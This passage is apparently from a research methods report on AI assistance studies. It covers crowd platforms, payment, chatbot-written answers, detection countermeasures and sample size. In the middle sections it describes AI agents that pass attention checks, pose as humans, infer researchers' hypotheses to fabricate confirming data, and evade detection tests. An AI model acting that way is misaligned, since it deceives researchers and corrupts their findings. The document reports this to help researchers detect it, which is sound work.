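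Since MTurk closed, every replication of an MTurk experiment has had to use another participant pool. If such a replication fails, the change of participants is one possible reason. A team can partly check this by running the replication on two current platforms. If the effect is missing on both, the choice of platform is less likely to be the reason.

### Participants who have seen it all before

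Researchers call participants "non-naive" if they have taken part in many studies and know the standard tasks. In 2017 Stewart and colleagues described the population behind MTurk samples as "surprisingly small" and highly experienced. Demand for these workers had also grown quickly. That year 24% of articles in *Cognition* and 31% in *Cognitive Science* mentioned MTurk or a similar marketplace, up from 5% or less five years earlier. MTurk let people take several studies in the same series unless the researcher blocked them from doing so.

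Experience of taking part in studies changes how people respond to frequently used measures. Someone who has seen a question whose obvious answer is wrong in five earlier studies will get it right without help, so a chatbot can't improve that person's score and the study will underestimate the chatbot's benefit for newcomers. Participants can also learn what to expect from researchers. After a few experiments in which the AI advice was sometimes deliberately wrong, they may check advice more suspiciously than they would at work.

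Quality filters that require a high approval score and hundreds of completed tasks make non-naivety worse, because they select the most practiced people. A better remedy is to write new questions and exclude anyone who took part in the team's earlier studies. A non-naive pool can still be useful, though, since the MTurk experiments in the PNAS project replicated about as well as laboratory ones.

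### Pay and bonuses

On MTurk, researchers could set pay very low. The Purdue Learning Lab's guide to running studies, *MTurk and Prolific*, says the lab used to pay 10 cents a minute, or $6 an hour, and now recommends at least the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Prolific requires at least £6 or $8 an hour and recommends £9 or $12. It calculates the rate from the median time participants took, so a researcher can't meet the minimum by underestimating the length of the study.

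The form of payment may matter more than the amount. Participants paid a flat fee earn more per hour by finishing sooner. Someone who gets $2.50 for a 15-minute study earns $10 an hour, or $20 by rushing through it in half the time. The approval score discourages the worst carelessness but gives participants no reason to think hard about whether the AI's advice is right.

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers in which crowdworkers made decisions with AI. Of the 88 that described the parts of their payment scheme, 47 combined base pay with a bonus and 41 offered base pay alone. Most gave no reason for the amount. Kaur and colleagues point out that these studies often simulate high-stakes decisions, but the participants' main motive may be the money rather than the imagined stakes. A crowdworker who wrongly rejects a fictional loan application loses nothing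 unless the researcher penalizes the error.

With a bonus for accuracy, participants lose money when they answer wrongly, but a small bonus is a weak incentive. At $12 an hour, a minute is worth 20 cents, so a bonus of 5 cents per correct answer pays for only 15 seconds of extra thought. A large bonus, however, gives people in the control group a reason to open a chatbot in another tab. Researchers could test whether the benefit of the AI depends on the bonus in their own task by randomly assigning both.

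### Do crowdworkers gain less from AI?

The most direct evidence on participant pools comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images). Across 420 papers, people with AI generally did better than people without it, but crowdworkers tended to gain less than other participants (P < 0.001). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be small.

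The same team had found no such difference two years earlier, in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). That meta-analysis covered experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older AI. The average gain over working alone was 0.62 standard deviations for crowdworkers and 0.66 for everyone else. Judging from the confidence intervals of the two averages, the true difference could have been anything from about 0.25 in favor of the others to 0.17 in favor of the crowdworkers. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, and the gap may have already existed with older AI or appeared only with generative AI.

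Both are comparisons across studies. Nobody randomly assigned people to be crowdworkers or gave all the groups the same task. Crowdworker experiments may differ from the rest in many ways, any of which could produce the gap.

Low motivation is an obvious possible explanation for the gap, and it could explain why the gap showed up only in the later analysis. In many of the older experiments, the AI's advice appeared on the screen automatically. A chatbot helps only if the user types a good question and reads the reply, which someone in a hurry may not do. But people in a hurry can also copy the chatbot's answer, which would increase their gain on any task where the chatbot is better than they are.

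The type of task could also matter. In the 2026 analysis, gains were larger where the AI alone beat people alone, and this advantage was concentrated in decision tasks, where people choose among options. If crowdworkers mostly did decision tasks, we would expect them to gain more than other participants, not less. But gains also varied with the kind of data and output, so finer differences between tasks could still explain the result.

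Expertise looks like a weaker explanation. In the 2024 analysis, the average gain was nearly the same for experts (0.67 standard deviations) and non-experts (0.63). Many participants who aren't crowdworkers are students, who may know no more about the task than crowdworkers do.

Short sessions are a plausible but untested explanation for differences between crowdworkers' and students' results. A crowdworker may use an unfamiliar tool for twenty minutes, whereas a student in a classroom study may have weeks to learn what it does well. An experiment could test this explanation by giving some crowdworkers an hour of practice before the measured task.

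Part of the gap may come from the statistics. These analyses divide each gain by the standard deviation of the scores, and crowdworkers probably vary more in ability than a class of students. If a chatbot adds one correct answer in both groups, the effect size is 0.5 where the standard deviation is 2 questions and 0.4 where it is 2.5. Small experiments in the 2026 analysis also reported larger effects than large ones. Crowdworkers are cheap to recruit, so experiments with them are probably bigger, and that alone could make their gains look smaller.

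Vaccaro and colleagues tested each characteristic separately and call these analyses exploratory, because the characteristics overlap and the method can't isolate their effects. A better test would recruit crowdworkers and professionals for the same task, with the same tool and session length, and randomly assign AI access within each group. The airplane-identification experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* met part of this standard, since the public and the West Point group did the same task. The two groups rejected correct advice almost equally often. For now, it would be a mistake to adjust a result from crowdworkers upward for professionals.

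### When laypeople stand in for experts

Using the public in place of specialists sometimes works well. Stewart and colleagues describe a project in which MTurk workers rated the ideology of sentences from political texts. Ratings from 15 workers were as good as those from five political scientists, and the workers could rate 22,000 sentences in under five hours for $360. The method works because averaging cancels out individual errors. Most AI assistance studies instead measure how well one person decides with one system's advice, so averaging can't correct the error when a doctor follows a bad suggestion.

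An experiment discussed by Vaccaro and colleagues in 2024 used the same design, interface and participant pool for several tasks, with an AI system that was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept the AI's answer every time. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

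If that is right, replacing doctors with crowdworkers can change a study's conclusion as well as its numbers. Laypeople reading an X-ray, like the people judging hotel reviews, score low on their own. The AI may therefore improve their scores a lot, but they can't tell when it is wrong. A radiologist may gain less from the AI but catch more of its errors. A hospital that relied on the lay study could overestimate the tool's benefit and wrongly conclude that its doctors should stop overruling it.

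Researchers can recruit specialists through a crowd platform, but they need to check the recruits' skills. *Software Engineering User Study Recruitment on Prolific* (2022) describes recruiting people who could program in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript code, and warns that participants may give false information to get into more studies. This is a serious problem when the skill is rare, even if most people are honest. Suppose that 30 people in a pool of 1,000 can program in Node.js and say so, and that 5% of the other 970 falsely claim the skill. Selecting everyone who claims it then returns about 79 people, of whom only 38% have it. If a short test passes 90% of those who have the skill and 10% of those who don't, the share rises to about 85%.

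A crowd sample is adequate when the claim is about ordinary people doing everyday tasks. The study of medical chatbots by Bean and colleagues fits this description reasonably well, although participants paid to imagine a headache are less worried than people who have one. Crowd samples also suit early tests of an interface, because a design that confuses crowdworkers will probably confuse other people too. Crowd samples are a poor basis for claims about people who rarely join such platforms, such as the very old or those who speak little English, and for claims about skills that take months to develop.

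Crowd samples are also inadequate for estimating how much a tool would help doctors, lawyers or programmers at their own work. A team that can't afford experts for the whole study can run the main experiment on crowdworkers, then repeat the central comparison with a few dozen experts, each working with and without the AI. That is too few to measure precisely how the experts' gain differs from the crowd's, but it may be enough to show that the experts gain nothing or do worse with the AI.

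## Are the participants' answers their own?

Crowdworkers can easily use a chatbot while taking part in a study. If they submit its answers as their own, the researchers are partly measuring the chatbot. In a study of AI assistance, the control group may be using the help it is supposed to do without. Preference evaluations are also affected, because a rater can ask a chatbot which of two answers is better and submit the chatbot's choice.

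### How AI-written answers distort the data

Some participants write their own answer and have a chatbot polish it. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes a survey of around 800 Prolific participants in which the most common reason for using AI was needing help expressing their thoughts. Polishing does little harm if researchers want to know what people think, but it spoils a study of how people write. Researchers usually can't tell a polished answer from one that a chatbot wrote from scratch.

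Other participants have an AI do the whole task, pasting in the question and submitting the reply. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, asked Prolific workers to summarize medical abstracts and ran the summaries through a program trained to recognize AI text. The summaries it labeled as AI-written were more alike than the rest (45.6% against 27.1% on a measure of similarity) and kept more of the keywords that carried essential information (40.1% against 31.2%). A researcher who didn't suspect AI use would conclude that crowdworkers summarize better, and more alike, than they do.

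AI use can also change the opinions a survey collects. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed people about drones and privacy. The suspected AI answers mentioned a median of four themes, compared with one in the human answers, but were more similar to one another. A request for drone operators to delete people's data appeared in nearly 30% of the human answers and 11% of the suspected AI answers.

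AI use inflates participants' scores on questions with right answers. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports that participants who seemed to have outsourced their answers scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. In the invented chatbot study, a gap of 1.5 standard deviations would be three more correct answers out of ten, which is three times the chatbot's apparent benefit.

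AI use can also create false agreement between raters. Suppose two people agree on 70% of items when they work alone, and a chatbot also agrees with each of them on 70%. If 10% of raters secretly use that chatbot, and it always gives the same item the same rating, average agreement rises only to 70.3%. If 80% use it, agreement rises to 89%, and the ratings look much more reliable than they are.

An AI agent, a program that uses an LLM to operate a web browser, can complete a study without human involvement once someone has started it. One person could run many agents, so a hundred rows of data might come from a single source. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that an agent can also infer what the researchers hope to find and produce data that confirm it. Careless participants mostly add noise, which tends to hide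 effects, but an agent that does this could make a nonexistent effect appear real.

AI can even affect participants who don't use it. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, point out that someone who suspects their partner in an online game is a chatbot may cooperate less, even if the partner is human.

### Estimates from 2023 to 2026

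The first estimates were high. In 2023, Veselovsky's team used a text classifier and keystroke logs to estimate that 33–46% of MTurk workers used LLMs on a task summarizing medical abstracts, as Xu and Malkin recount. In July 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues gave the same abstracts to 168 Prolific workers without any instructions about AI, and estimated that 33–35% used LLMs. The classifier had no information about copying, but it flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied and pasted text and only 9% of the others, which is fairly good evidence that it detected real AI use.

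In a 2024 survey that Zulkey describes, about a third of the Prolific participants said they had used an LLM to help answer open-ended questions. Fewer than 10% said they did so very frequently.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analyzed keystrokes from 928 people in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted text they apparently hadn't typed, even though the researchers had taken steps to deter AI use. The paper's simulations suggest that this much undetected cheating can shrink an effect by 10% and raise the number of participants a study needs by up to 30%.

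In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk. They flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted something into every open question, or who admitted using AI. These made up 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. With about 50 people on each platform, the Prolific figure is imprecise (95% interval about 2% to 19%), but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

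*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study of ten platforms, detected automated respondents in 11–16% of MTurk responses and in at most 1% of responses on every other platform.

The newest evidence comes from the ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the times of these chats to 712,930 study submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, then had an AI model judge whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer. The model judged that it had in 1% of submissions. Those judgments could be wrong, but only 1.76% of submissions overlapped with any ChatGPT message, so the true rate of ChatGPT use in these histories can't be much higher.

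### Why the estimates differ

The biggest reason is that some studies count people and others count submissions. Of the workers Sehgal and colleagues observed, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. But they had submitted about 1,750 studies each on average, so even a regular user might have worked unaided almost all the time. The "third of participants" from 2024 is likewise the share of people who had ever used AI, not the share of survey answers that came from chatbots.

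Self-reports also seem to run low. Sehgal and colleagues separately surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. Of those asked directly, 11% said they had used AI on a study. Others took part in a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list are true of them, so nobody can tell which ones. That method gave an estimate of 14%. About 63% of the sample used ChatGPT every week, and if those weekly users behaved like the workers who donated their histories, at least 43% of the whole sample had used it on a study. The donors may have been unusually experienced, but that would have to account for a large gap. In the 2023 work, only 11 of 31 people whose summaries showed clear signs of AI use admitted it.

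Counting weak signals can make researchers overestimate AI use. In the drone survey, 30.7% of participants copied or pasted something at least once when the survey allowed it, often for innocent reasons. Detection can also miss a lot of AI use, because about half of the AI-assisted submissions in the chat histories involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which contain no prose to check.

How often participants use an LLM also depends on the task. Veselovsky and colleagues chose summarizing because it is laborious for people and easy for an LLM. Most studies on Prolific give participants less reason to use one, so a rate measured on one kind of task shouldn't be applied to the other. Rates differ just as much between platforms, and the highest come from MTurk.

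The date may matter less than expected, since Sehgal and colleagues found no increase in cheating over more than three years. But they saw only ChatGPT use, and 76.5% of the donors also used another AI service more than once a month. If people gradually moved their cheating to other chatbots, the researchers would have missed it.

For a typical Prolific study, 1% is therefore a better starting guess than 33%. For studies that ask for a lot of writing, the guess should be nearer 9%. In the invented study of sixty people, a rate of 1% would mean slightly better than even odds that nobody secretly used AI. At 9%, we would expect five or six people to have done so.

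### Westwood's warning about AI agents

For years researchers relied on attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer, to remove careless people and simple bots. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that passed such checks in 99.8% of 6,000 trials. Its answers fitted a consistent identity, with an age, income and education level. On questions designed to detect an AI, it gave the human answer every time. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response came from a human.

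The paper attracted a great deal of attention and won an award from the journal that published it (Dartmouth, *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study*, 2026), but it also drew strong objections. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues argue in *Reply to Westwood* (2026) that answering a survey is much easier than operating inside a platform such as Prolific, where an agent would need an account with a believable history and would have to avoid the platform's monitoring across many studies. Westwood didn't test any of that. Litman of CloudResearch made the same point to the Association for Psychological Science, comparing the two tasks to robbing a piggy bank and robbing a bank vault.

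The critics have commercial interests. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, another used to advise it, and Litman's company sells access to participants. Each side also complains that it can't inspect the other's tools. Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood withheld the agent's code, while Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody outside Prolific can verify the checker used in the ten-platform study. Withholding code built to fool surveys seems reasonable, but it means readers have to rely on Westwood's account.

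In a trial, Prolific's checker identified all 125 surveys that AI agents had completed and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by humans. The responses it flagged on MTurk were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots that the team ran on the same survey did better than humans on nearly every measure. This suggests that the flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots rather than an agent like Westwood's.

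*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) is a later university study whose methods others can examine. The team first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to be sure they were human. Some tests were useless because more than 16% of these people failed them, and others because AI agents passed them. The team kept the best five tests and flagged anyone who failed at least one. This flagged 2.4% of the verified humans, 6% of participants on Prolific and 41% of those from MTurk, with five other sources between about 9% and 20%.

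A person who pastes in a chatbot's reply can fail the same tests as an agent, so these figures are not counts of agents. The difference between the Prolific rate and the rate for verified humans could also be due to chance. But the results for several other platforms are less reassuring than the 1% in the ten-platform study, and researchers who use those platforms shouldn't assume the problem is confined to MTurk.

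To check whether better agents could have slipped through unnoticed, Zhang and colleagues asked outside experts to build agents that would avoid detection. The tests caught every agent whose designer hadn't seen the survey. One designer who knew the tests and could practice on them built an agent that escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1. Nobody would profit from using it at that price, but this protection will weaken as models become cheaper. The loss also might not deter someone who wanted to sway a political poll.

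Agents therefore appear to be rare on the platforms that screen their members most carefully. But Westwood is right that an attention check can't establish that a respondent is human, so researchers who rely only on such checks might not notice if agents became common. Westwood also acknowledges that rushing through surveys for the money is probably still the most common form of fraud.

### What countermeasures achieve, and what they cost

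The simplest measure is to ask people not to use AI. In a second experiment in 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of the summarizing task. The estimated rate of AI use was 27.6% with no countermeasures and 24.0% when workers were directly asked not to use it. Combining the request with an obstacle, either showing the text as an image or blocking copy and paste, lowered the rate to about 16%. Asking people to use their own words made no clear difference.

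Among summaries that the classifier labeled as human, those from people who had received the direct request contained fewer essential keywords. Perhaps the request made people less careful. But the classifier probably missed some AI-written summaries, which tend to keep more keywords. If the request reduced the number of these, the average keyword count would fall even if people wrote just as well as before.

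Xu and Malkin also asked Prolific participants to agree to complete the drone survey without AI. They flagged none of 50 people given this request, compared with four of 50 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Requests may work better on some AI agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three commercial browser agents on their surveys. Google's Gemini refused every time, and Anthropic's Claude refused in all 30 runs where the survey asked for human answers only. Perplexity's agent completed the survey in seven of 30 such runs.

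Xu and Malkin blocked copy and paste in a survey on MTurk. They estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, well below the 83.7% in the unblocked survey, though they had to use different signs to detect it. But 29.4% of the responses were now useless, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. People who had no intention of answering properly apparently found another way to finish. Less AI use did not mean better data, and blocking also removed the best evidence of who was using AI. Xu and Malkin didn't test blocking on a platform with more conscientious participants, where the result might be different.

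Comprehension questions were useful even though chatbots answer them easily. In the drone survey, only 67.4% of suspected AI users answered the multiple-choice check correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. The suspected AI users may have used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest without reading.

Several measures used together catch more than any one alone. An earlier version of *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text. For the main study, the researchers blocked pasting and added bot tests and an instruction that only software would normally read. Sixteen people followed the hidden instruction, but only two of them also had suspicious bot-test scores. A few participants passed every check but submitted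 identical nonsense.

Every extra test also flags some innocent people, which matters most when AI use is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 participants are AI agents, and a set of tests flags all 10 along with 2.4% of the humans, or about 24 people. About 70% of the flagged participants would then have done nothing wrong. Excluding all 34 from the analysis does little harm, but refusing to pay them would be unfair to most of them.

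### What researchers do now

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. The share who received such answers is probably higher, because some researchers may not have noticed them. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of this survey.

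Forty-one of the 44 researchers had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions. The most common were warnings, used by 21, and attention checks, used by 19, although Westwood's agent passed such checks. Only ten had blocked copy and paste. Half of those who took no precautions said they weren't sure what to do.

To spot AI use, 28 of the 44 looked for an AI-like writing style and 28 for unusually fast completion. Speed is a doubtful sign. Suspected AI users in the drone survey took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though that difference could be chance. Sehgal and colleagues also found that AI help was more common in submissions that took longer. Fast finishers may well be careless, but copying text between a survey and a chatbot doesn't necessarily save time.

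After finding AI-written answers, 25 of the 44 excluded them and six kept them in the data without special treatment. Seventeen rejected workers' submissions, while 13 took no action against the workers. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, about the same as for unassisted ones. They also confirmed 60 cases in which the study's instructions had explicitly banned AI and the researchers had made a payment decision, and all 60 workers were paid.

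Platforms are better placed than individual researchers to deal with AI-assisted submissions, because they can see the same worker across hundreds of studies. Sehgal and colleagues found that 5% of the workers they observed produced 64% of these submissions. Without those 21 people, the overall rate would have fallen from 1% to 0.4%.

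## How many participants and tasks does a claim need?

A study may have too few participants to support its claim, even if they all answer honestly. The invented chatbot study, with 30 people in each group, had only about a 48% chance of detecting a gain of half a standard deviation. The number of people a study needs depends mainly on how small an effect the researchers want to detect.

### Sample size for two groups

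Suppose a study has n people in each group and measures the effect in standard deviations (Cohen's d). The standard error of the estimate is then about √(2/n). An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means that 80% of possible estimates should clear that cut-off. For a bell curve, this happens when the true effect is 0.84 standard errors above the cut-off. So the study needs

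d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

and solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting a d of 0.5 therefore takes about 63 people per group, and a d of 0.2 takes about 392. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people. A stricter significance threshold of 0.5% replaces 1.96 with 2.81, which raises the constant from 15.7 to about 26.6.

| True effect (d) | People per group, 5% level | People per group, 0.5% level |
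|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 107 |
| 0.3 | 174 | 296 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 666 |

The rule agrees closely with the software researchers use. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) planned for a d of 0.35 and arrived at 130 people per group, where the rule gives 128. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), an experiment on writing with AI, needed 78 people per group to detect a d of 0.5. It used a significance threshold of 1.25% to allow for several comparisons and tested for differences in one direction only. The researchers aimed for 100 people per group, which left room for the 16 people they later excluded.

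The hard part is choosing d. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), which tested AI help with puzzles, assumed an effect equivalent to a d of about 0.9 and recruited 22 people per condition. If the true effect were 0.5, a simple comparison of two such groups would detect it only about 38% of the time. Adjusting for how well each person did beforehand roughly halves the number of people a study needs if scores before and after correlate at 0.7.

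A team can use past results to choose its sample size. In their 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found an average benefit of 0.53 standard deviations, which would call for about 56 people per group. But the benefit varied greatly between experiments, so a new tool could easily have a much smaller one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends planning for 0.3 to 0.4 where a field has no benchmark. Starting from the smallest benefit that would affect a decision seems better still. If an improvement of half a question out of ten would justify paying for the invented chatbot, the team should plan for a d of 0.25, which calls for about 251 people per group.

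Detecting an effect also takes fewer people than measuring it precisely. With 63 people per group, the 95% interval extends about 0.35 on each side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.5 would leave anything from 0.15 to 0.85 plausible, which covers both a barely noticeable benefit and a large one. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 would take about 768 people per group.

A claim that AI makes no real difference also needs a large sample. Researchers have to rule out every effect large enough to matter, which statisticians call equivalence testing. Ruling out effects of 0.2 standard deviations or more in either direction, with 80% power, takes about 428 people per group even if the true effect is exactly zero.

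### Why small studies exaggerate

A small study that finds a significant effect will often overstate it. Suppose the invented chatbot's true benefit is only 0.2 standard deviations, or 0.4 questions. With 30 people per group, the standard error is about 0.26, so only estimates above about 0.5 reach significance. The study has about a 12% chance of getting a significant result. A significant estimate in the right direction would be at least 2.5 times too large, and on average about three times too large.

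If the true effect is 0.2, an estimate of 0.2 isn't significant in a study of this size. With 392 people per group, the average significant estimate would be only about 12% too high.

About one in 40 of the small study's significant results would wrongly indicate that the chatbot does harm. A low P value from a small study is therefore weak evidence about the size of a benefit.

### Why more answers are not more people

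Many AI assistance studies give each participant a series of short tasks. If 50 people do 20 tasks each, the study has 1,000 answers, but someone who is good at the first task will probably be good at the others. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between people. The "design effect" then gives the factor by which the answers overstate the amount of independent information:

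design effect = 1 + (tasks per person − 1) × correlation

With a correlation of 0.3, this is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 1,000 answers are worth about 149 independent ones. Doubling the number of tasks would raise that only to 157, while doubling the number of people would raise it to 299. With this correlation, 50 people can't supply the equivalent of more than 167 independent answers, however many tasks they do.

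Ignoring the problem can produce false findings. Suppose researchers put 25 of these people in each group and analyze the answers as if they came from 1,000 different people. Their standard error would be about 2.6 times too small. If the AI had no effect, they would get a "significant" result about 45% of the time instead of 5%.

A simple solution is to calculate one average per person and compare the averages. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a study of personalized assistants, took a similar approach to its sample size. Its 34 participants repeatedly chose between two responses, and the researchers treated the people, not their individual choices, as independent. They calculated that 32 people would be enough if about 74% of choices favored the personalized response, compared with 50% by chance.

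When each person works both with and without the AI, general differences in ability largely cancel out, so this design effect overstates the problem. But people also differ in how much the AI helps them, and adding tasks can't make up for testing few people. The same issue arises in meta-analyses, with experiments in place of people. Vaccaro and colleagues had 1,955 effect sizes from 451 experiments and used a model that treats results from the same experiment as related.

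### Tasks are a sample too

Researchers usually want to claim that an AI system helps with a kind of work, such as diagnosis or programming. The study's tasks are a sample of that work, just as the participants are a sample of the system's users.

Suppose an AI system's average benefit is 0.3 standard deviations, but the benefit varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3. Tasks where the AI adds 0.6 would be common, as would tasks where it adds nothing. A study with four tasks would have a standard error of at least 0.3/√4 = 0.15, however many people took part, so an estimate of 0.3 would have an interval from about 0 to 0.6 at best. The researchers would also have to estimate the variation between tasks from the same four tasks, which widens the interval to about −0.2 to 0.8.

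With 20 tasks, the minimum standard error falls to about 0.07. No participant has to do all of them. A team could write 100 tasks and give each participant a random five, which covers far more of the work in the same session time.

*Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) covers only four tasks: making tea, pinwheels and a dessert quesadilla, and one medical scenario. Its twelve participants followed guidance from an AI agent, followed paper instructions or worked unassisted. Such a study can show how people use the agent in a kitchen, but its average result would be a poor guide to a fifth task, particularly a medical one.

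Statistical models can account for differences between tasks. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested ways of correcting people's misunderstandings of AI explanations, with 320 participants from Prolific. Its analysis included a random intercept for each participant and each test question, which allows for some people being better and some questions being harder. The model would also need a random slope to allow for the tool helping more on some questions than on others. This matters because the effect of the guidance did differ between categories of question (P < 0.001).

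A claim about only the tasks tested avoids the extra uncertainty of generalizing to other tasks. A hospital that wants help with one standard form can test the assistant on that form alone, but a company that says its assistant improves "office work" needs to test it on many more tasks.

### Claims about who benefits

Researchers often want to know whether AI helps some people more than others. In the invented study, the team might ask whether the chatbot helps novices more than experts. This would be a claim about an interaction, in which the effect of one thing (the chatbot) depends on another (expertise).

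Suppose half the participants are novices. Measuring the difference between the novices' benefit and everyone else's then takes four times as many people as measuring the overall benefit equally well. The team estimates each group's benefit from half as many people, which doubles the variance (the square of the standard error). Subtracting one benefit from the other adds the two variances, which doubles the total again. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also gives a factor of about four.

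Detecting an overall benefit of 0.5 takes about 126 people in total, so detecting a difference of 0.5 between the novices' benefit and the experts' takes about 500, and detecting a difference of 0.25 takes about 2,000. With the original 60 people, the team would have about a 16% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5.

A common mistake is to test each subgroup separately and compare which results are significant. Suppose the novices in the study of sixty gain 1.6 questions, which is significant, and the experts gain 1.0, which is not. These results don't justify claiming that the chatbot helps only novices, because the difference between the gains is 0.6 questions, with an interval from about −1.4 to 2.6, so the experts may well have benefited more. The framework recommends testing the interaction directly, choosing the subgroups in advance and stating when a study is too small for the comparison.

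Studies of interactions need fewer participants when the relevant feature varies within each person's session. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested whether the effect of AI support depended on both the correct answer and whether the AI was right. A simulation suggested that 340 people, 85 in each of four conditions, would give 82% power to detect a small interaction of this kind. That is fewer people than the rule of four might suggest, probably because each person could see both correct and incorrect AI advice.

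The researchers had to recruit many more people than that. In their second experiment they excluded 209 of 551 participants, and most of those who failed an attention check (130 of 196) were in the control group, which had no AI support. The researchers suggest that these people weren't used to reading text in the interface and missed the instructions hidden there. If so, the people left in the control group may have been unusually attentive, which would make the AI look less useful than it was, even with a larger sample.

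### Sample sizes in practice

Most published studies are smaller than these calculations recommend. *Small, Medium, Large?* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to extract statistics from papers published at the HCI conference CHI between 2019 and 2023. The median sample was 50 people in comparisons between groups and 28.5 when each person took part in every condition. These figures are approximate, because in a manual check the AI model got the number of participants wrong for 12 of 64 tests.

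A study that splits 50 people into two equal groups has 80% power only for effects of about 0.8 or more. Ortloff and colleagues estimate that a medium effect in between-group comparisons at CHI is 0.44. The study would detect an effect of that size about a third of the time, and would need about 162 people to reach 80% power. Published effects tend to be exaggerated, so the true requirement is probably higher.

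Few researchers seem to have done this calculation. Ortloff and colleagues cite a count in which only 5 of 519 experimental CHI papers used a power analysis. In their own data, the median sample for group comparisons ranged from 24 people in mixed and augmented reality to 244 in security and privacy, excluding a broad category of social and professional topics. Studies that need special equipment are usually small, whereas online surveys can be large.

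Samples at CHI used to be even smaller. *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (Caine, 2016) found that the most common sample size in 2014 was 12 people and the median was 18. The later figures aren't directly comparable, because Caine also counted interviews and other studies without statistics. After Caine removed outliers, the median was 15 for in-person studies and 77 for remote ones.

Reviews of research on explainable AI, which tries to show users why a system gave its answer, find similar numbers:

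- *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covered 121 user studies with an average of 95 participants. Eighty-one of them had fewer than 100.
- *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 users per study. About half of the quantitative studies had 16 or fewer, and sixteen people in two groups give 80% power only for effects of about 1.4 or more.

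The studies discussed by Paskov and colleagues have more statistical power, with a median of 110 participants. A study of that size, split into two equal groups, has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.53 standard deviations, the average benefit in the 2026 meta-analysis. But half of these studies were smaller, and even one of median size would usually miss an effect of 0.2.

Security research had much the same problem. *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies (Extended Version)* (2020) calculated the maximum statistical power of each study, assuming it used its whole sample for one comparison. Under that assumption, roughly half the studies could reliably detect a medium effect, and almost none could detect a small one reliably.

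Some researchers report that their own studies lacked statistical power. *It makes you think* (2025) tested whether "provocations", short critiques of an AI system's suggestions, made people think more critically. With 12 people per condition, the study had 80% power only for effect sizes of at least 1.2, but the effects observed in its questionnaires were between 0.45 and 0.49. Detecting effects of that size would have taken about 65 to 78 people per condition. The researchers say that even 26 per condition, enough to detect a large effect, would have been prohibitively expensive.

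### The dispute over small specialist studies

Researchers can afford to recruit a few hundred crowdworkers, but usually not a few hundred surgeons or laboratory workers. They disagree about what to do when the right participants are scarce.

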